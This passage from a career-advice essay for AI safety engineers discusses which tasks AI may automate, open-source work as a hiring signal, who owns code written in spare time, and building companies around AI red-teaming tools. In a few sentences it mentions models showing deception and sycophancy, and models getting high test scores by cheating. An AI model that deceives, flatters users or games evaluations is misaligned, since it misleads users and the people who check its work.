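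A crash might also make people who had warned about powerful AI look foolish for a while, even if slower progress didn't prove them wrong. But it wouldn't necessarily destroy most technical jobs, because larger companies would probably buy failing AI companies for their staff, and people would keep using the models. An engineer might keep their salary but lose most of the value of their equity.

### Which skills AI may replace

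In August 2026, AI agents did well at a type of work that many safety engineers are paid to do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

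"Well-characterised" in the title means that somebody had already identified each failure and found a way to measure it, so an agent could try a method, see the score and try again. It is unclear how well the methods would work on the largest models. Even with these limits, it would be unwise to plan a career around improving scores on existing measures.

Models have done worse at judging research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would match at least 55 of the 92 labels, or 60%, about 4% of the time, and this was the best of several models, so luck may explain part of its score. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Wang (2026) repeated the test in November and found that two newer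 models scored near chance and one scored below it.

Research judgement as a whole may still be automated. The experts' labels may be wrong, and comparing two proposals on paper is only one kind of judgement. Another is choosing the next experiment in an existing project. The result may arrive the same day and show whether the choice was good, and agents can learn from that feedback.

The most exposed tasks are therefore those where a computer can easily check the result and a failed attempt does no harm. They include retraining a fraud classifier on new messages, adapting an existing test to a new model, reproducing a published result, and searching for training changes that reduce a known failure. Deciding how many honest customers a bank may block is less exposed, because the bank has to answer for the decision. Finding out whether a model got a high score by cheating is also less exposed,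 because nobody can tell from the score alone. AI can help read the transcripts, but if it may share the flaws of the model it is checking, someone needs to check its work too.

Most jobs mix tasks that are exposed to AI with tasks that aren't. Suppose an engineer spends 70% of her time on exposed tasks and AI takes over nine-tenths of that work. Her job then takes 37% of the time it did before, so she can do about 2.7 times as much. If employers want twice as much of this work as before, they need about a quarter fewer engineers, but if they want ten times as much, they need almost four times as many. Cheaper experiments may well increase demand, but nobody knows by how much.

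When an engineer's work becomes obsolete, an employer can move them to new tasks. A startup may not have time to change its product, as Coordinal found when AI labs' own coding agents caught up with it. Volunteers lose no income, but a tool they spent years on may lose its users.

Secrecy can also reduce the value of an engineer's skills. Someone who spends four years protecting a lab's model weights may learn a great deal but be unable to show any of it to another employer, whereas a volunteer's code and reviews are public.

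### The risk of ambitious work

One way to avoid easily automated tasks is to choose harder problems, but a researcher may spend years on one and have nothing to show an employer. Braun wants safety researchers to be much more ambitious and try to solve fundamental problems that could transform people's ability to control AI, but he complains that jobs and funding reward less ambitious work. He guesses that Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that works like a human brain, could earn over ten times as much by doing such work at a lab.

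A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment*, a critique of how the field chooses its problems, says funders hesitate because it is hard to know whom to fund if nobody can recognise good work for years. In the discussion of Braun's post, someone estimated that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate many of these proposals, and that most of those people have strong opinions and their own research to do.

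One reply to Braun accepted that jobs discourage ambition but denied that funding does. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker supported this by counting about $40 million in grants over the past year for mathematical work aimed at stronger guarantees of safety. If a researcher costs $400,000 a year, that would pay for 100 people for a year, a large number in a field this small, though the grantmaker didn't claim it was enough. Coefficient Giving also describes Project Tailwind as a call for ambitious initiatives, and another grantmaker, in *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, seeks technical work that might apply even to superintelligence. The complaint is therefore more convincing about pay and jobs than about grants.

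Ambition can also waste talent. The same critic thought that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model computes its answers, had probably been bad for the field because so many good people could have been working on something else. The critic also thought its ambitious image had made researchers careless in their claims of progress. Others said that ambition can make people ignore interesting results that don't fit a grand plan, and that newcomers learn more from small projects with quick feedback. Braun agreed about newcomers, and said he had mainly wanted to thank people who took the risk without high pay or recognition.

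The disagreement is partly about how much the rare successes are worth, and no data can settle that yet. For an individual engineer, experience and savings matter more. Someone who already has good references can spend two years on a project that may fail and still find a job, particularly if they release usable software during that time. A newcomer whose first project fails has neither the references nor the software, and may struggle to prove that the idea was at fault.

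## Combining the paths and moving between them

An engineer can follow more than one path, either at the same time or in turn. A volunteer may get a job through an open-source project, and an employee may leave to found a company around a free tool. How well such moves go depends a good deal on whether outsiders can see the engineer's earlier work and who owns it.

### Why open-source work can lead to a job

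Lerner and Tirole (2000), in *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, asked why skilled programmers would work for nothing. Their answer was that some of the reward comes later, as job offers, easier access to venture capital and the respect of other programmers. To earn these rewards, programmers have to show that they are talented, which economists call signalling. Lerner and Tirole expect the motive to be stronger when:

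- the people who matter can see the work
- effort makes a large difference to the result
- the result reveals a lot about the person's talent.

Open-source work meets these conditions better than most jobs do. An employer can read the code, see who wrote it and judge whether the problem was hard. With work done at a company, outsiders usually see only the finished product, and a supervisor's decisions may have helped or harmed the programmer's part of it.

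The same reasoning predicts that volunteers will neglect useful work that few programmers see, such as writing documentation or assessing vulnerability reports in a private tracker. The curl project now handles its less serious flaws in public, so volunteers who assess them leave a record that an employer can check.

Lerner and Tirole drew mainly on the histories of three projects, and noted that founders of companies such as Netscape and Red Hat had first shown their talent in open source. But successful people are easy to find afterwards, so we can't use these examples to estimate how often volunteering leads to success.

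### What Apache contributors earned

Hann, Roberts and colleagues (2002) studied whether contributing to open source affects wages in *Economic Incentives for Participating in Open Source Software Projects*. They looked at three projects of the Apache Software Foundation, which ranks its contributors. Ordinary developers need someone else to add their changes to the official code, while "committers" can add changes themselves. Apache promotes contributors for good work over a long period, so the researchers could separate the effect of rank from the effect of sending many changes.

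A survey of contributors in November 2001 received 325 replies, 137 of them from people who reported income earned in the US. The analysis compared wages in 2000 with each person's contributions and rank in 1999, allowing for education, experience, type of employer and recent job changes. The number of accepted changes had no detectable effect on wages. Committers and people of higher rank earned about 29% more than the rest.

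If employers were paying for skills learned on the project, people who contributed more should have earned more. The results fit signalling better, because an employer can check a rank in a minute but would need days to judge a hundred code changes. But the sample was small. Of the 137 people, 93 had started contributing in 2000 or later, so the estimated effect of rank depends on fewer than 44 people.

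Hann, Roberts and Slaughter (2013), in *All Are Not Equal*, followed Apache contributors for six years and found a smaller effect, with higher Apache rank associated with wages up to 18% higher. Contributors who managed Apache projects earned an additional premium if their paid job was also in IT management. On a $150,000 salary, 18% is $27,000 a year, but the Apache promotion may not have caused all of it, because someone who becomes a better engineer is likely to rise both at Apache and at work.

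Programmers behave as if employers notice open-source work. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck (2024), in *Career Concerns As Public Good*, compared GitHub users who relocated for a new job with users who relocated for other reasons, about 22,900 people in all. Those changing jobs were about 12% more active in open source while they were searching, though the effect didn't appear among people who went to big technology companies. The projects behind the increase attracted less interest from other users, which suggests that people looking for work don't always choose the projects the community needs most.

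### Does the signal survive AI?

All this evidence comes from before AI could write a convincing contribution. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows what may have changed. Suppose a quarter of applicants are strong engineers and, before AI, 60% of strong applicants and 20% of the others could get a change accepted by a well-known project. Half of the applicants with an accepted change would then be strong. If AI raises those acceptance rates to 80% and 60%, only 31% of them would be strong, compared with 25% of all applicants. If 10% of strong applicants and 1% of the others can earn the right to approve other people's changes, 77% of applicants with that right would be strong.

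An accepted open-source change is probably much weaker evidence about its contributor than it used to be. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal software SwiftTerm, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026), he says the fixes used to be plainly wrong but are now roughly right. A maintainer may have good reason to accept such a fix, but an employer can learn little from it about the person who sent it.

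Employers still value public code. In a survey by CodePath, an organisation that trains computing students, 34% of employers counted it among the top signs that a candidate was ready for a job. About the same share chose internships, and half as many chose a prestigious university. Technical interviews were the most common choice, at 54%.

For *The Open Source Resume* (2025), Saha, D'Andria and Menezes asked 20 US hiring managers what a student would need to have done to make them regret not offering an interview. Most wanted sustained work: six to ten solved problems of different kinds, improvements nobody had asked for, and comments on other people's code that led to changes. Each manager signed a promise to interview a few students who met their criteria, so the answers are more credible than ordinary survey replies. However, the researchers run a programme that places students in open-source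 projects, and they found some of the managers through partner companies and their own contacts.

AI can imitate some of this evidence too. De Icaza describes contributors who paste a maintainer's criticism into a chatbot and send back whatever it produces. An employer can still detect this by asking the contributor why they rejected another solution, or by speaking to the maintainer.

A project's popularity is also an imperfect measure of skill. In *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) studied how many other packages came to depend on each contributor's work. Some people's work was repeatedly more successful than others', but a lasting personal advantage explained only about a fifth of that pattern. The rest behaved like momentum, with one success temporarily helping the next. They detected no change after ChatGPT's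 release, but their data end in September 2025, before most of the recent surge in AI-written pull requests.

Volunteers may find it harder to start contributing to open-source projects than to impress an employer with that work later. In February 2026, GitHub began letting projects accept pull requests only from existing collaborators, or turn them off entirely (GitHub, 2026). In June it added a limit on how many pull requests an outsider can have open, and then a way to stop outsiders from reporting problems, according to Visual Studio Magazine (2026). Rust, Godot and curl have tightened their rules on contributions, as Gooding (2026) reports in *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration*.

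Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain several Apache data projects, used to review newcomers' work first because teaching them was an investment. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026), he says he will now concentrate on people who use the software. Another maintainer closed three correct pull requests that fixed spelling mistakes in comments, because he thought the sender only wanted credit (Neil, 2026, *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*). This suspicion can hurt honest newcomers. Raskin and colleagues found that maintainers' reasons for rejecting pull requests ranged from failed builds to a feeling that the code looked AI-generated.

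Open-source work probably still helps employers judge engineers whom a project already trusts, and it may help even more if fewer people can earn that trust. For everyone else, a long list of small accepted changes is now weak evidence. It was never very strong evidence, since the number of changes had no detectable effect on wages even in 2000.

### Who owns code written in spare time

In the US, an employer normally owns the code that employees write as part of their job. Many contracts also contain an invention-assignment clause, in which the employee agrees to transfer rights in inventions to the employer. A broad clause may cover things the employee makes at home at the weekend.

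Section 2870 of the California Labor Code limits these clauses. An employer can't use one to claim an invention that an employee developed entirely in their own time and without the employer's equipment, supplies, facilities or trade secrets. The exceptions are inventions that result from the employee's work for the employer, or that relate to its business or its "actual or demonstrably anticipated research or development".

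The exception for related work matters a great deal in AI defence. An engineer at an accounting-software company who writes a new attack for garak at home on her own laptop probably keeps her rights to it, but an engineer at a frontier lab who does the same may well not, because testing models is part of the lab's business. As a result, the engineers whose skills are most useful to a safety project often have the least protection.

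The employer has to tell employees about the section 2870 limit in writing, but under section 2872 an employee who relies on it in court has to prove that it applies. Dated records and a separate computer help to prove this. Using the company's AI account is risky, since the employer could argue that it counts as equipment. Section 2870 refers to inventions and doesn't mention copyright, which protects most code, so a written agreement is safer than relying on the statute. Some employers put the protection in the contract itself, as Caltech does by reproducing section 2870 in its agreement with staff. Several other US states have similar laws, but many don't.

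Before contributing, an engineer should settle these points with the employer:

- Which projects the permission covers, and whether it includes reviewing and releasing code as well as writing it.
- Who owns the work, and whether the engineer may publish it under the project's licence.
- Which computers, accounts and working hours are off limits.
- Whether the company has to approve each change. A maintainer can't wait three weeks for approval of an urgent security fix.
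- What to do about a flaw that also affects the employer's own products.

The employer's answer should be in writing, from someone with authority to give up the company's rights, which a friendly manager often lacks. This also protects the project, which may otherwise have to remove code that the volunteer had no right to give away. Under Apache's standard agreement, contributors confirm that they have any permission they need from their employer.

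### Building a company on an open-source tool

A company can give away its main program and charge for extras, such as running it for customers, support or features that large organisations need. Eric Allman wrote the email program Sendmail while at the University of California, Berkeley, and by 1998 it handled an estimated 80% of email traffic. Lerner and Tirole describe how the company he founded in 1997 sold easier-to-use interfaces and services, while two of its engineers worked almost full-time on the free version.

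A company that offers a free tool needs only a small share of its users to pay. If 10,000 teams use the tool and one in 200 buys a $40,000 yearly subscription, the company earns $2 million a year. The founders have to decide what to keep out of the free version. If they give everything away, few customers have a reason to pay, but if they charge for the most important protections, many users go without them.

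Promptfoo followed this model. Ian Webster saw the need for such a tool while leading work on language models at the chat company Discord, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. The free framework came first and the commercial platform later, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) explains.

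Its number of users is less clear. The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used it, that 130,000 were active each month, and that it had users at over a quarter of Fortune 500 companies, or more than 125. The Next Web gives 125,000 developers and "30-plus" such companies. The lower company figure may count only paying customers, but The Next Web calls them users. Either way, many people were using the tool when OpenAI agreed to buy the company in March 2026.

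Both sides promised to continue the open-source project, though TechInformed describes OpenAI's public commitments as limited. The licence protects users most. A buyer generally can't withdraw an open-source licence from versions already public, so anyone may keep using and changing them. But the buyer can still move its engineers to other work, put new features only in the paid product, or release later versions under stricter terms.

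Unhappy users can then fork the project, developing their own version from the existing code. But forking helps little unless people maintain the new version, because a tool for attacking AI models soon becomes outdated if nobody adds new attacks. Lerner and Tirole argue that programmers stay with a project's leaders as long as they trust them to put the software ahead of commercial interests. At Promptfoo, a good test of that trust will be whether the free version keeps getting strong tests for OpenAI's own models.

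Before selling their company, founders can protect a tool by giving control of it to a nonprofit. Sendmail's free version, for instance, belonged to a nonprofit consortium. The company may then sell for less, because the buyer gets less control. Volunteers who contributed code normally receive nothing from a sale, so founders who expect to sell would do well to tell them early.

### A job first, then founding

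There is little direct evidence on which order of moves works best, but it is possible to work out what each step teaches and what it costs to undo. An engineer who wants to found a company after working for someone else might proceed like this:

1. Take a job close to the problem. The engineer learns what customers struggle with, meets possible co-founders and saves money. Webster's time at Discord taught him what existing security tools missed.
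2. Prepare without building. The engineer can read the contract, see a lawyer and work out a budget. A prototype related to the employer's business is risky at this stage, even if the engineer makes it at home.
3. Resign, then build, using none of the former employer's confidential information.
4. Look for customers and investors, with a date for stopping if neither appears.

California law makes the third step safer than many engineers may expect. In *Whitewater West Industries v. Alleshouse* (2020), an engineer left a company that made water attractions and helped found a competitor. His old contract covered some inventions he made after leaving, and the company used it to claim his new patents. The appeals court ruled the clause invalid, partly because California doesn't let contracts stop people from practising their profession, as Manatt's *California Law* explains. Hunton, another law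 firm, notes that employers can still claim related inventions by current employees. Ownership can therefore depend on when an idea first took shape.

The engineer would lose almost nothing by reversing the first two steps, but someone who resigns from a lab gives up any unvested equity and loses access to its unreleased models and internal data. A former founder can often find another job, though the evidence on how easily is mixed. Once a company has investors and customers who depend on its product, the founder's decision to stop also affects them.

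A secretive job also leaves the engineer with little to show investors, who may have to rely on a former manager's word. *Informational Hold-Up, Disclosure Policy, and Career Concerns* (Blatter and Niedermayer, 2008) presents an economic model in which a talented developer may at first prefer a lower-paid open-source job because outsiders can see the work.

### Volunteering first, then a job

A volunteer who wants a job should start with software they already use, because maintainers such as Lamb now give users priority. In the first months, the volunteer learns how the code works and how its maintainers make decisions. The volunteer also finds out whether they enjoy the work before their income depends on it. After that, they learn more from reviewing other people's changes and assessing reports than from sending another small fix, and this work gives maintainers a reason to trust them.

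The choice of open-source project affects which employers notice an engineer's work. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute see contributions to Inspect, and METR's engineers use the tool too. A recommendation from one of them could count for more than the code itself, because AI-defence employers rely heavily on people they know. Work on curl is better evidence for an application to a security firm. It makes sense to apply once a maintainer can describe the volunteer's judgement from experience, and to keep the current job until then.

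Volunteering is almost entirely reversible. A volunteer can stop after any week and lose only time, though the code stays public under its licence, as does a record of any bad mistakes. If the project never offers more responsibility, the volunteer will have learned something but have little to show an employer.

Taking a job can restrict a volunteer's open-source work. Even if the volunteer's tool was unrelated to their old employer's business, it may be central to the new employer's, which may let the new employer claim future code. The new employer may also require approval for each contribution, or forbid work on a tool that competes with its own. If a sole maintainer has to stop suddenly, the tool's users have nobody to fix urgent flaws. The best time to negotiate permission to continue is before signing the contract, while the employer is trying to hire the engineer, who can still decline.
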